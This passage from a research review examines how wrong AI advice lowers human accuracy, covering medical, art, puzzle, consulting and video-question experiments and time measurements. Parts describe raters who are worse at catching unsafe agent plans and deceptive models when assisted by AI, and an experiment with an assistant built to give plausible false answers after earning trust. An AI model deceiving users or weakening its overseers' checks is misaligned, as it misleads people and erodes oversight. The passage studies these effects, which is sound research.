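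The table shows these results alongside those for the X-rays and for a trip-planning experiment that Liu also reanalysed. The last column shows the fall in accuracy as a share of initial accuracy.

| Task and participants | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after wrong advice | Fall in points | Share of initial accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, students | 59.0% | 49.4% | 9.6 | 16% |
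| X-rays, qualified radiographers | 68.6% | 64.3% | 4.3 | 6% |
| Art, non-experts | 51.2% | 34.0% | 17.2 | 34% |
| Dermatology, professionals | 51.0% | 43.9% | 7.1 | 14% |
| Trip planning, online participants | 47.3% | 45.7% | 1.6 | 3% |

The 10-point difference between art and dermatology may not come from professional training. Both groups started at about 51%, but the experiments used different questions and different advice, and the art advice may have been more convincing. Liu calls the contrast a descriptive difference between studies and does not present it as an effect of expertise. The trip-planning result is another reason for caution, because the 258 participants, who were recruited online, lost only 1.6 points, less than the dermatology professionals lost in their own field.

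The dermatology professionals may also have lost less because they paid less attention to any advice. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer about 85% of the time, compared with 67% in the art task. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the right answer only 10% of the time, compared with 31% in the art task. Ignoring every suggestion avoids the loss from wrong advice, but it also removes any benefit from the AI. Within the art task, people who did better with misleading advice tended to do worse with correct advice. The qualified radiographers gained as much from right advice as the students did, which would suggest better judgement and not just stubbornness, but that evidence comes from very few decisions.

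In Liu's chess example, participants chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and could then change their minds. In one group, the AI gave good advice 80% of the time for the first 20 trials and 20% of the time for the last ten. Participants' final moves were good 69.6% of the time in the ten trials before the change, 20.8% in the five trials after it and 32.8% in the last five. The baseline for the initial fall of nearly 49 points is performance with mostly good advice, so the fall combines the loss of useful help with the harm done by bad advice. It is not comparable with the 17.2 points in art.

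Experience probably reduces how much accuracy people lose when advice is wrong. In the mammography, X-ray and autism experiments, less experienced people did worse with wrong advice than more experienced people, though none of the three gives a reliable estimate of how much more accuracy they lost. Experience doesn't fully protect people, since wrong advice also lowered accuracy among the dermatology professionals and among the hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

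### People who check AI output

AI developers pay people to judge whether a system's output is true, honest and safe, and they use these judgements to train and monitor the system. As the output grows longer and more complicated, developers would like AI to help with the judging. The reviewer may then see a wrong suggestion from one AI system while trying to catch another system's mistake.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. The raters decided, for example, whether a plan for an AI agent was dangerous, whether a model was being deceptive, or whether an answer was factually correct. At least three people rated each item in each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's answer.

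Some raters worked without help, while others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short supporting argument. The candidates appeared in random order, so raters could not tell which one the model preferred. In another condition, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Raters could edit those answers.

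AI help made little difference to overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without AI, 61.7% with Sonnet's candidates and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, and from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong. These losses of 16.1 and 14.4 points are similar to those on the puzzles.

The overall figures don't show these losses because accuracy rose on the items the models got right, by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the items. The 16.1-point fall on those items lowers overall accuracy by 5.6 points, and the 7.3-point rise on the other 65% adds back 4.8, which gives the observed drop of 0.8 points.

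These gains and losses are not equally important for a reviewer, because a review improves the final answer only when the model is wrong and the reviewer is right. Raters paired with Sonnet made such a correction on 12.7% of all items when unassisted and, by the same calculation, on only about 7% when shown Sonnet's candidates. On one set of detailed unsafe plans, raters recognised the danger 89.7% of the time without help, 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions.

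The models' mistakes were concentrated on items that people also found difficult, unlike the AI's mistakes on the X-rays. Unassisted raters correctly judged only 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong, compared with 62.5% of all items. If Shi and colleagues had compared assisted accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong with unassisted accuracy on all items, the loss would have appeared to be 42 points instead of 16.

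Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational. They collected data for each condition in separate online studies, and their records do not establish that raters were assigned to conditions at random. The assisted raters could therefore have been less able or less careful than the unassisted ones, but that would not easily explain the results. Weaker raters should also have done worse on the items the models got right, and the assisted raters did better on those.

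A more serious limitation is that "wrong" refers to the answer a model gave when it worked alone, which was not always the advice the rater saw. In two of the eight sets of items, the model could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. On one of these, a set of factual questions, Sonnet's candidates lowered overall accuracy by 26.3 points. Some raters may have seen bad advice on items counted as ones the model got right, and others could have seen good advice on items counted as ones it got wrong. Sorting the items by the advice raters saw would give a better measure, and might well show a larger loss.

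Showing the raters several answers did not protect them either. When Sonnet's preferred candidate was wrong but another candidate on the screen was right, only 11% of raters who chose a listed answer chose the right one on the deception items, and 16% did on items about which of two replies a person had preferred. With at most three candidates, choosing at random would have found the right answer at least a third of the time.

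## How a wrong suggestion displaces a correct answer

Wrong advice lowered accuracy on puzzles, film questions, diagnoses and safety ratings, by anywhere from under two points to about 20. Part of this variation comes from what people do before they answer. They decide whether to consult the AI, and they may or may not have formed their own answer before seeing its suggestion. If they have, they can compare the two. They then accept or reject the suggestion, and anyone who rejects it still has to find the right answer.

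### From question to answer

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who said in a questionnaire that they enjoy effortful thinking opened the chatbot less often, so they saw fewer of the errors that could have lowered their accuracy.

Wrong advice can displace a correct answer in two ways. A person may abandon a correct answer they have already reached, or they may stop working before they reach one they would have found alone. Experiments that ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's advice measure only the first kind of loss, while comparisons with an unaided group measure both kinds combined.

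In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) studied how people compare advice with an answer they already have. They recruited more than 1,100 online workers for tasks such as dating a painting or deciding whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic. Participants answered on a sliding scale between two options, saw advice and could then move the slider. The advice was based on the average answers of about 50 earlier participants, but the researchers told some people it came from an AI and others it came from humans.

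Participants moved the slider noticeably in 34% to 54.5% of cases, depending on the task and the supposed source of the advice. Vodrahalli and colleagues explain the results with a two-stage model. In the "activation" stage, a person decides whether to use the advice, and in the "integration" stage, they decide how far to move the slider. The supposed source affected only activation, and people used advice more often when it was attributed to the source they thought was better at the task. Once they decided to use it, they moved the slider about equally far whether the advice was attributed to humans or to AI.

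Confidence mattered more. By the model's estimates, the odds that a person would move the slider fell by about 44% for each standard deviation of extra confidence in their first answer, and rose by about 24% for each standard deviation of extra confidence in the advice. An unsure person who receives confident but wrong advice is therefore at particular risk. When people used advice that agreed with their first answer, they tended to become surer of it, so someone who has already written "ten cents" has less reason to check once the chatbot agrees.

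In the same study, 37 dermatologists decided from a photograph whether to biopsy a patch of skin. The AI advice came from a real image-recognition model. Those who received it changed their answers noticeably in about 30% of cases, as did those whose advice supposedly came from humans. More experienced dermatologists did so less often.

Rejecting a wrong answer is enough to find the right one when a question has only two options, but on an open question the person still has to work it out. In Shaw and Nave's pooled results, people who opened the chatbot and saw a wrong answer rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer in 7.1%, so about three-quarters of rejections led to the right answer. With pay and feedback, the figures were 37.1% and about 5%, and nearly nine in ten rejections led to the right answer. With the thirty-second limit,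 they were 6.2% and 13.8%, and fewer than a third did. The limit left people little time to replace an answer they had rejected, and some of the failures may be people who ran out of time, since the researchers scored unanswered puzzles as wrong.

### The accuracy formula

When the advice is wrong, a person is right only if they do not follow it and reach the right answer themselves. Across many people and questions, this gives:

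*accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − share of trials on which people follow the advice) × accuracy on the remaining trials*

A trial is one person's attempt at one question. If people have to open the AI to see its advice, the share of trials in which they follow the advice is the share in which they open the AI, multiplied by the share of those trials in which they then follow it.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed the wrong advice on about 42% of trials (52.8% × 79.8%) and answered those incorrectly. Their overall accuracy was 31.5%, compared with the roughly 27% expected if they had matched the unaided baseline of 45.8% on the remaining trials.

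To find where the extra 5 points came from, we can split the remaining trials into those where people left the chatbot closed and those where they opened it and rejected its answer. Shaw and Nave do not report accuracy for each group in the first experiment, so the table is based on the assumption that the pooled success rate after a rejection, about 74%, also applies there. The accuracy with the chatbot closed is then calculated by subtraction.

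| What people did when the advice was wrong | Share of trials | Accuracy | Contribution to overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the chatbot and followed it | 42.1% | 0% | 0 points |
| Opened the chatbot and rejected its answer | 10.7% | about 74% | 7.8 points |
| Left the chatbot closed | 47.2% | about 50% | 23.7 points |
| All trials | 100% | 31.5% | 31.5 points |

By this estimate, rejected suggestions account for about 3 of the 5 extra points. Many of the people who rejected "ten cents" could probably have solved the puzzle without a chatbot.

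The type of error also helped them, because a person who rejects "ten cents" has ruled out by far the most common mistake. In Hagendorff and colleagues' test of similar puzzles, about 84% of the human answers that avoided the tempting error were correct. If the chatbot had answered 37 cents, more people would presumably have rejected it, but many of them would then have answered ten cents.

A third possibility is that the wrong answer made some people think harder than they would have alone. Shaw and Nave's theory allows for this, since an AI answer that looks odd can prompt a person to start reasoning. That would be a benefit of seeing the error, whereas the other explanations only concern who rejected it and which mistakes people could still make. We can't tell from the published results how much each explanation contributed. A researcher would need to know what the same people would have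 answered before they opened the chatbot, and asking them could change what they do.

The other 2 points come from people who left the chatbot closed. They may have been somewhat better at the puzzles, but their 50% accuracy is close enough to the baseline that the difference could be chance. In the second experiment, people who opened the chatbot once or never did not differ reliably from the baseline either.

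The formula also gives a rough estimate of accuracy if everyone saw the wrong answer. If 79.8% of people followed it and three-quarters of the rest solved the puzzle, accuracy would be about 15%, and the wrong-advice loss would be about 31 points instead of 14.3. This probably overstates the loss, because people who chose not to open the chatbot might have been less willing to follow it.

### Experiments in which people mostly rejected wrong advice

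*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people were much more resistant to AI advice. The datasets contain about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people, who chose between two answers in tasks such as recognising skin cancer or spotting deepfake videos. When people were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. They also usually kept their own answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, adopting the AI's answer only 34% of the time.

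Berger and colleagues tested an alternative to giving people AI advice, called a "hybrid confirmation tree". A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this by combining the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI. The method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points.

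When the AI was wrong, however, the confirmation tree's accuracy was 11.89 points below that of people with advice and 17.19 points below that of people without AI. People with wrong advice were therefore about 5 points less accurate than people with none. The same subtraction for cases where the AI was right gives a gain of about 5.5 points from advice. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, advice raised accuracy by about 3 points overall.

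To explain these results, Berger and colleagues use signal detection theory, which researchers developed to describe how well people distinguish a faint signal from noise. Here the signal is correct advice. The *hit rate* is how often people adopt correct advice that opposes their own answer, and the *false alarm rate* is how often they adopt wrong advice that does so. The accuracy of people with advice is then the sum of three probabilities:

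*accuracy = P(person right, AI right) + P(person right, AI wrong) × (1 − false alarm rate) + P(person wrong, AI right) × hit rate*

In the model, people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. If the AI is always wrong, only the middle term remains, and a person is right only if they started with the right answer and kept it. The loss from wrong advice is then the unaided baseline multiplied by the false alarm rate.

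Two further quantities describe how people respond to advice. *Discrimination*, written *d′*, is their ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Response bias*, written *c*, is their general reluctance to take advice, and it is negative if they tend to accept it:

*d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)*

*c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]*

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. The hit rate of 34% becomes −0.41 and the false alarm rate of 20% becomes −0.84, so *d′* is 0.43 and *c* is 0.63. The people in the ten datasets were poor at telling right advice from wrong and reluctant to take either.

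Applying the same formulas to Shaw and Nave's average rates gives a different pattern:

| Experiment | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination (*d′*) | Response bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Shaw and Nave, Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
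| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

The comparison is only rough, because Shaw and Nave's rates cover everyone who opened the chatbot, including those who would have given the same answer anyway. Still, without pay and feedback, the puzzle solvers were about as poor at telling right advice from wrong as the people in the ten datasets. They lost more when the advice was wrong mainly because they were much more willing to take it. Pay and feedback made them considerably better at telling right advice from wrong, but changed their general willingness to take advice much less.

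Reluctance to take the AI's advice can also lower accuracy. In one dataset, people had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. According to the model, they would have matched or beaten the confirmation tree by taking more of the AI's advice, even without getting better at spotting its errors.

The 80% rejection rate implies a loss larger than 5 points. Based on the published shares, people were initially right in about 57% of the cases that the AI got wrong, so giving up a fifth of those answers would have lowered accuracy by about 11 points. Berger and colleagues average the two results in different ways, which may explain some of the difference. Some answers would also have changed without advice, and changes from wrong to right restore some of the accuracy.

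### Did answering first make the difference?

In six of the ten datasets, people answered before seeing the advice, which may partly explain why the loss was smaller than in Shaw and Nave's study, where participants could open the chatbot before thinking at all. That explanation doesn't apply to the other four, where some people saw the advice together with the question and others worked without AI. In those four datasets, Berger and colleagues inferred how many people had followed the advice by comparing the two groups.

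| Task | Cases | AI accuracy | When people gave their own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rearrest | 1,983 | 67% | Just before the advice |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 54 | 78% | Just before the advice |
| Skin lesions, from Vodrahalli and colleagues | 24 | 83% | Just before the advice |
| Skin lesions, second dataset | 196 | 80% | In an earlier phase of the study |
| Colonoscopy lesions, experts and non-experts (two datasets) | 504 in each | 79% | At least two weeks earlier |
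| Beer and book reviews (two datasets) | 50 in each | 84% | No first answer |
| Genuine or fake hotel reviews | 319 | 87% | No first answer |
| True or false headlines | 40 | 52% | No first answer |

Berger and colleagues report that people in all ten datasets rejected wrong advice more often than the second person in the confirmation tree did. People therefore did not need a first answer to resist wrong advice. The colonoscopy results also count against the explanation, because the doctors had judged 504 video clips at least two weeks earlier and can hardly have remembered most of their answers.

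The overall loss of 5 points is weaker evidence on this question. By a rough count from the table, over nine-tenths of the cases in which the AI was wrong come from the six datasets in which people answered first, and about two-thirds come from the rearrest task alone. If each case counted equally in the average, the 5-point loss mainly reflects people who had answered first and shows little about how much the others lost.

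Answering before seeing the advice also doesn't guarantee a small loss. In Liu's reanalysis, people who had done so lost 17.2 points on the art task. The rearrest study tested the effect of order directly by randomly assigning people to answer before or after seeing the same advice, although Berger and colleagues used only the data from people who had answered first. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), who ran the study, concluded that seeing the algorithm's prediction at the start did not pull participants' own predictions towards it. The algorithm was a simple statistical model that gave only a prediction, so the order might still matter with a chatbot that explains its answer.

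Other differences between the experiments could explain the smaller loss just as well. People who opened Shaw and Nave's chatbot had chosen to ask for help, while those in the ten datasets received the advice whether they wanted it or not. The chatbot's error was also the answer that many people already had in mind. And some of the advice counted as wrong in the ten datasets gave people no wrong answer to adopt. For example, ChatGPT was unsure about 65% of the true headlines, and the researchers counted "unsure" as incorrect. Answering first may have reduced the loss somewhat, but there is no good evidence that it was the main reason.

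### How a rejected suggestion can still influence people

The accuracy formula leaves out any influence a suggestion has after a person rejects it. Older experiments on judgement and problem solving without AI give some reason to think that rejected suggestions do have such an influence.

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. People watched the wheel stop, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% for those who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65. People's estimates stayed closer to the number on the wheel than they should have, even though it had nothing to do with the question and they were free to reject it. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*.

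An AI's estimate could act as an anchor too. Suppose a chatbot values a used car at $9,000 and the owner thinks this is too high. If the owner settles on $8,000 but would have given a more accurate $6,000 without the chatbot, the rejected suggestion has still increased their error. An experiment that measured only whether people adopted the AI's figure would count the owner as having resisted it. A yes-or-no task can't show this effect because it has no intermediate answers. Researchers could look for it on Shaw and Nave's puzzles by comparing the wrong answers of people who rejected the chatbot's figure with those of people who never saw it. If the first group's answers cluster more closely around that figure, the rejected suggestion still influenced them.

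A first idea can also narrow the search for a solution. Psychologists call this a *mental set*, or the *Einstellung* effect. Luchins (1942) demonstrated it in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* by asking people to measure out a quantity of water with three jars. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the task is to get 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100 units (127 − 21 − 3 − 3).

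After five problems with this solution, people received one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The same method works here (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3 is much quicker. Most people who had practised the long method kept using it, while people without the practice usually found the short one. Luchins also included a problem with jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, which only the short method solves (28 − 3 = 25). Many people who had practised the long method failed to solve it, although the subtraction is trivial.

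In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave expert chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a well-known five-move sequence and a less familiar three-move one. The players quickly found the familiar sequence. When asked for a shorter one, they said they were looking for it, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the squares involved in the sequence they already had. Players of similar strength found the three-move solution when the researchers altered the position so that the familiar one no longer worked.

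*Inflexibility of Experts*, a paper by the same three researchers from the same year, estimated the size of the effect. When the familiar solution was on the board, experts were about as good at finding the better one as players three standard deviations below them in skill. The strongest players were the least affected.

The chess players believed they were searching freely, so someone who tries to ignore an AI's suggestion may not fully succeed either. But these results should be applied to AI with caution, for two reasons. First, in both the jar and the chess experiments, the initial idea came from the person's own practice or knowledge, and an AI's suggestion may be easier to set aside. Second, the initial idea worked and was only slower than the alternative, so people had no strong reason to drop it. The experiments therefore resemble getting a flawed but usable AI suggestion, such as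 clumsy code that runs, more than getting an answer that a person has recognised as false. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who rejected the chatbot's answer usually went on to solve the puzzle. They showed no sign of a strong mental set, though they were probably better puzzle solvers to begin with.

### When the answer is right and the explanation is wrong

A person may also accept a correct answer from an AI but learn something false from its explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested whether this harms people's later work. They asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone first classified six photographs alone, then twelve more either without help or with one of three types of help from OpenAI's GPT-4o: the name of the style, the name with a correct explanation, or the name with an incorrect explanation.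 The named style was always right, but an incorrect explanation might attribute typical Art Deco features to an Art Nouveau building. Finally, everyone classified six new photographs without AI.

| Help with the twelve photographs | Accuracy with this help | Later accuracy without AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Style only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Style and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
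| Style and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations impair people's ability to do the task on their own, which they call a "misinformation effect". Their figures support a narrower conclusion. People who had seen incorrect explanations later scored about 9 points lower than those who had seen correct ones, and even this difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (corrected p = 0.085). They scored only 2 points lower than people who had seen no explanations, which could easily be chance, and 12 points higher than people who had never had AI.

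They probably did better than the unaided group because they could learn about the architectural styles from twelve correctly labelled photographs, even with misleading captions. Participants could also open a correct description of the three styles while they worked, which would have helped them notice a bad explanation.

Incorrect explanations may have made people worse at describing architectural styles afterwards. Spitzer and colleagues asked everyone to describe each style and used a language model to score the descriptions. People who had seen incorrect explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only the names of the styles and 57.2% for those who had worked without AI. Only the difference from the names-only group was statistically significant. People who had seen incorrect explanations classified new buildings better than those who had worked without AI,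 but they were no better at explaining what distinguishes the styles, and possibly worse.

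## Accuracy and completion time measured together

As in the bat-and-ball example, a person who accepts a wrong suggestion should finish early, and one who doubts it and does the work anyway should finish late. If researchers report one average time for everyone who received wrong advice, these two effects partly cancel. The group can be faster or slower than people without AI, and its accuracy can be higher or lower.

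### Faster and more accurate

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, measured both time and accuracy in an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They released a working paper in September 2023 and published the study in *Organization Science* in March 2026. The AI was the spring 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.

Every consultant first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on writing good prompts. Of those with GPT-4, 97.6% used it at least once, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants didn't open the chatbot on almost half of the puzzles.

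About half of the consultants (385) developed a new shoe for a neglected market through 18 tasks, from brainstorming to writing a press release. The researchers had tested these tasks in advance to make sure GPT-4 could do them well. Consultants without AI scored 4.38 out of 10 for quality and took 83.7 minutes to reach the last task, while those with GPT-4 alone scored 5.68 and took 60.6 minutes.

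### Faster and less accurate

The other 373 consultants worked on a problem that the researchers designed to be too hard for GPT-4. Tasks that seem equally hard to a person can be easy or impossible for an AI, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the uneven boundary between the easy tasks and the impossible ones a "jagged technological frontier".

The consultants received a spreadsheet of a company's figures, along with notes from interviews with its employees. They had to tell the chief executive which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth and suggest how to improve that brand. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion unless the user guided it.

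| Group | Correct | Average time | Correct recommendations per hour | Wrong recommendations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes | 1.35 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes | 1.37 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 and prompting guidance | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes | 1.37 | 0.92 |

GPT-4 lowered accuracy by 13.9 points without the guidance and by 24.5 points with it. The last two columns, calculated from the published averages, show that all three groups produced correct recommendations at almost the same rate, but the groups with AI produced wrong ones at two to four times the rate of the group without it. Whether the time saved is worth the extra errors depends on how serious a mistake is. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, puts the break-even point at about 48 minutes of a consultant's time per wrong answer.

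The wrong recommendations were also well written. Graders who did not know the right answer scored each recommendation for coherence and persuasiveness. The average score was 5.86 out of 10 without AI, 6.90 with GPT-4, and 7.33 with GPT-4 plus guidance. AI raised the scores of wrong recommendations as well as right ones, so a client would have found little in the writing to suggest a mistake.

The consultants had reason to be careful. The strongest performers earned a favourable report to their supervisors, the weakest lost a credit towards their bonus, and the firm does not reward people for finishing early. Dell'Acqua and colleagues conclude that the consultants relied too heavily on the AI.

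That is plausible, but the averages don't show who saved the time. Suppose 30% of the consultants with GPT-4 alone accepted its answer and finished in 15 minutes, while the rest took as long as the people without AI. The average would be 30.9 minutes, as observed, but it would be the same if GPT-4 had helped everyone get through the material 18% faster. Lijo adds that even a consultant who knew how often GPT-4 failed might have checked very little if a mistake in an experiment seemed unimportant.

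The size of the loss also depends on a single business case and a model from 2023. A newer model might solve the case, and the same consultants would then presumably gain from using it.

Consultants who received GPT-4 and the prompting guidance were 10.6 percentage points less accurate than those who had GPT-4 alone, and finished 4.7 minutes sooner. The difference in time is statistically significant. The difference in accuracy is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08), so it may be partly or entirely due to chance.

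If the guidance did harm, it most likely did so by encouraging people to hand more of the problem to GPT-4. It covered how to use the tool effectively, and on the shoe tasks, where GPT-4 was good, consultants with guidance did slightly better work than those without (5.86 against 5.68). Relying more on GPT-4 would help on those tasks but hurt on the brand problem. Better prompts may also have produced a more convincing case for the wrong brand. The guidance does not seem to have made people faster with the tool in general. On the shoe tasks, consultants who had it took about four minutes longer than those who did not, though that difference could be due to chance.

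Dell'Acqua and colleagues did not test any of these explanations. Their platform recorded every prompt and reply, so a researcher could count how often the consultants in each group simply asked for the answer and how often they challenged it.

**Questions about videos.** In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave participants an assistant that started to deceive them partway through. The 917 participants, recruited online, answered three questions about three YouTube videos in each of three rounds. The videos covered the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. Some participants were given videos of under a minute and others videos of one to five minutes.

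The researchers randomly assigned people to use the videos alone, with a helpful AI assistant, or with a deceptive one. Both assistants used Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which could process the videos itself. The deceptive assistant gave helpful answers for two rounds and plausible false ones in the third, so people encountered the errors after they had learned to trust it.

When the videos were long, people who had the deceiving assistant finished the third round 24.1% faster than people who had only the videos. Møller and colleagues report that the deceiving assistant lowered accuracy by 5.1 points on questions where people had watched the part of the video containing the answer, and by 32.5 points, to around 20%, on questions where they hadn't.

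People chose whether to watch, and the assistant influenced that choice, so the 5.1-point figure alone doesn't show that watching is strong protection. In the third round, people with the deceiving assistant and long videos answered 60% of the questions without watching the relevant part. People with only the videos did so for about 25% of questions over the whole experiment.

Counting all the questions together gives a fairer estimate. Accuracy on the long videos was about 43% with the deceiving assistant, by a rough calculation from the published rates. Without AI, it was between 72% and 77%, depending on how many of those questions people answered without watching. Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 30 points, much more than on the puzzles or the film questions. People's confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 with or without the assistant.

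### Slower and less accurate

With short videos, the deceiving assistant lowered accuracy by 9.4 points when people had watched the relevant part and by 29.1 points when they had not. People with the assistant also took 1.5% longer on the third round than people with only the videos.

| Videos | Change in third-round time with the helpful assistant | Change with the deceiving assistant |
|---|---|---|
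| Short | 15.1% faster | 1.5% slower |
| Long | 37.1% faster | 24.1% faster |

The 1.5% slowdown is small and could easily be chance, since the paper's main text gives no statistical test for it. The comparison with the helpful assistant is more informative. People took longer with false answers than with the helpful assistant, by about 17% of the unaided time for short videos and 13% for long ones. With long videos, they still finished faster than without AI because they had saved so much time by not watching.

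Møller and colleagues infer that some people became suspicious and spent time checking the assistant's answers. The viewing records partly support this. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part on 7.9% of questions when the assistant was helpful and 15.7% when it was deceptive. With long videos, the shares were 9.9% and 13.8%.

These extra checks are too few to explain the whole delay. If they alone had caused it, each check would have added about twice the time an average short-video question took without AI, and more than three times the average for a long-video question. Some people may also have questioned the assistant further, or hesitated when its reply contradicted something they had already seen.

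The experiment did not measure suspicion directly, and the paper does not compare the times of people who accepted a false answer with those of people who rejected one. Watching a video is also an imperfect sign of checking, because someone can watch out of interest, or doubt a reply and submit it anyway.

### Slower and at least as accurate

Extra time can also improve the work. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues (2025) in which physicians with AI assistance took 119 seconds longer per case and scored 6.5% higher for their reasoning. This result combines the AI's right and wrong output, so it does not show whether the physicians spent the extra time catching errors.

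AI can slow people down even when it makes no mistakes, because they have to write a prompt, wait for the reply and read it. The time with AI is then:

*time with AI = prompting time + waiting time + reading time*

If using the AI takes longer than the person would have needed alone, even a perfect answer makes them slower. Checking and repairing a wrong answer would add more time.

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured this overhead with 24 simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a misspelled word. The tasks were of 12 types, each with an easy and a harder version. The researchers randomly assigned 1,001 people to work alone or with GPT-4o, and those with GPT-4o had to send it at least one prompt. They compared completion times only for acceptable answers, after removing the 4.7% of responses from people working alone and the 2.3% from people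 with AI that were wrong or low-quality.

AI made people reliably faster on six tasks and slower on five. The table lists ten of these eleven tasks because the paper's text does not name the fifth task on which people were slower.

| Task | Average time with AI compared with working alone |
|---|---|
| Write a five-sentence product review | 89 seconds faster |
| Make a long passage clearer | 81 seconds faster |
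| Give five other words for "enjoy" | 57 seconds faster |
| Summarise a 200-word text | 37 seconds faster |
| Add seven numbers | 31 seconds faster |
| Summarise a 50-word text | 23 seconds faster |
| Decide a long version of the trolley problem | 22 seconds slower |
| Name one Olympic medallist | 31 seconds slower |
| Name the colour made by mixing white and black | 35 seconds slower |
| Name the colour made by mixing six colours | 41 seconds slower |

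AI helped most when people would otherwise have had a lot to write, read or calculate. It did worst on questions that can be answered in a word or two, which take longer to type into a chatbot than to answer. Across the easy versions, people took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 seconds with AI. Over all 24 tasks, people with AI averaged 48.7 seconds prompting and 37.6 seconds dealing with the reply.

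Reading can also take up most of the time. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), by the same team, reports a similar experiment that included a logic problem. People had to construct an argument with the same form as an example, using statements about a pot of water on a stove. GPT-4o tended to give long, abstract replies, and one participant asked it for something simpler. People with the chatbot took about 111 seconds longer on this problem than people working alone. The researchers again excluded wrong answers, so this comparison covers only people who answered correctly.

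### Expected and actual time savings

Yu and colleagues also asked 600 people to predict how long the tasks would take. On average, they expected to need 99.0 seconds alone and 43.3 seconds with AI, a saving of 55.7 seconds. The people who did the tasks took 93.7 seconds alone and 86.2 seconds with AI, a saving of 7.5 seconds that was not statistically significant.

People predicted their speed without AI well but expected to be twice as fast with AI as they were. In the team's other experiment, participants expected AI to save them 68.5 seconds, but overall times with and without it did not differ reliably. Becker and colleagues (2025) found a similar misjudgement among experienced programmers, who expected AI tools to speed them up but took 19% longer with them.

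One possible reason is that people confuse time with effort. People using AI found the simple tasks easier, rating their effort at 1.74 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.36 for people working alone. If typing a prompt and waiting feels like less work, it may also seem quicker.

Two further experiments in *The efficiency-gain illusion* suggest that using AI does not correct the mistake. In one, people could choose whether to use the chatbot. They used it on 38% of the easy tasks, although only 20% of the predictions for these tasks had favoured AI. In the other, the researchers made some people use AI for two tasks and others work alone, then let both groups choose. Those who had used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Researchers therefore need to time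 people, rather than just ask them, to find out whether AI saves time.

### Timing accepted and rejected errors separately

To test directly whether people accept wrong advice quickly and reject it slowly, researchers would have to assign wrong advice at random, time each answer, and report the times separately for people who accepted it and people who rejected it. None of the experiments discussed so far does all of this. Dell’Acqua and colleagues report one average time per group, Møller and colleagues timed whole rounds of three questions, and Yu and colleagues removed the wrong answers. Shaw and Nave randomized the wrong advice but do not report response times in their main text.

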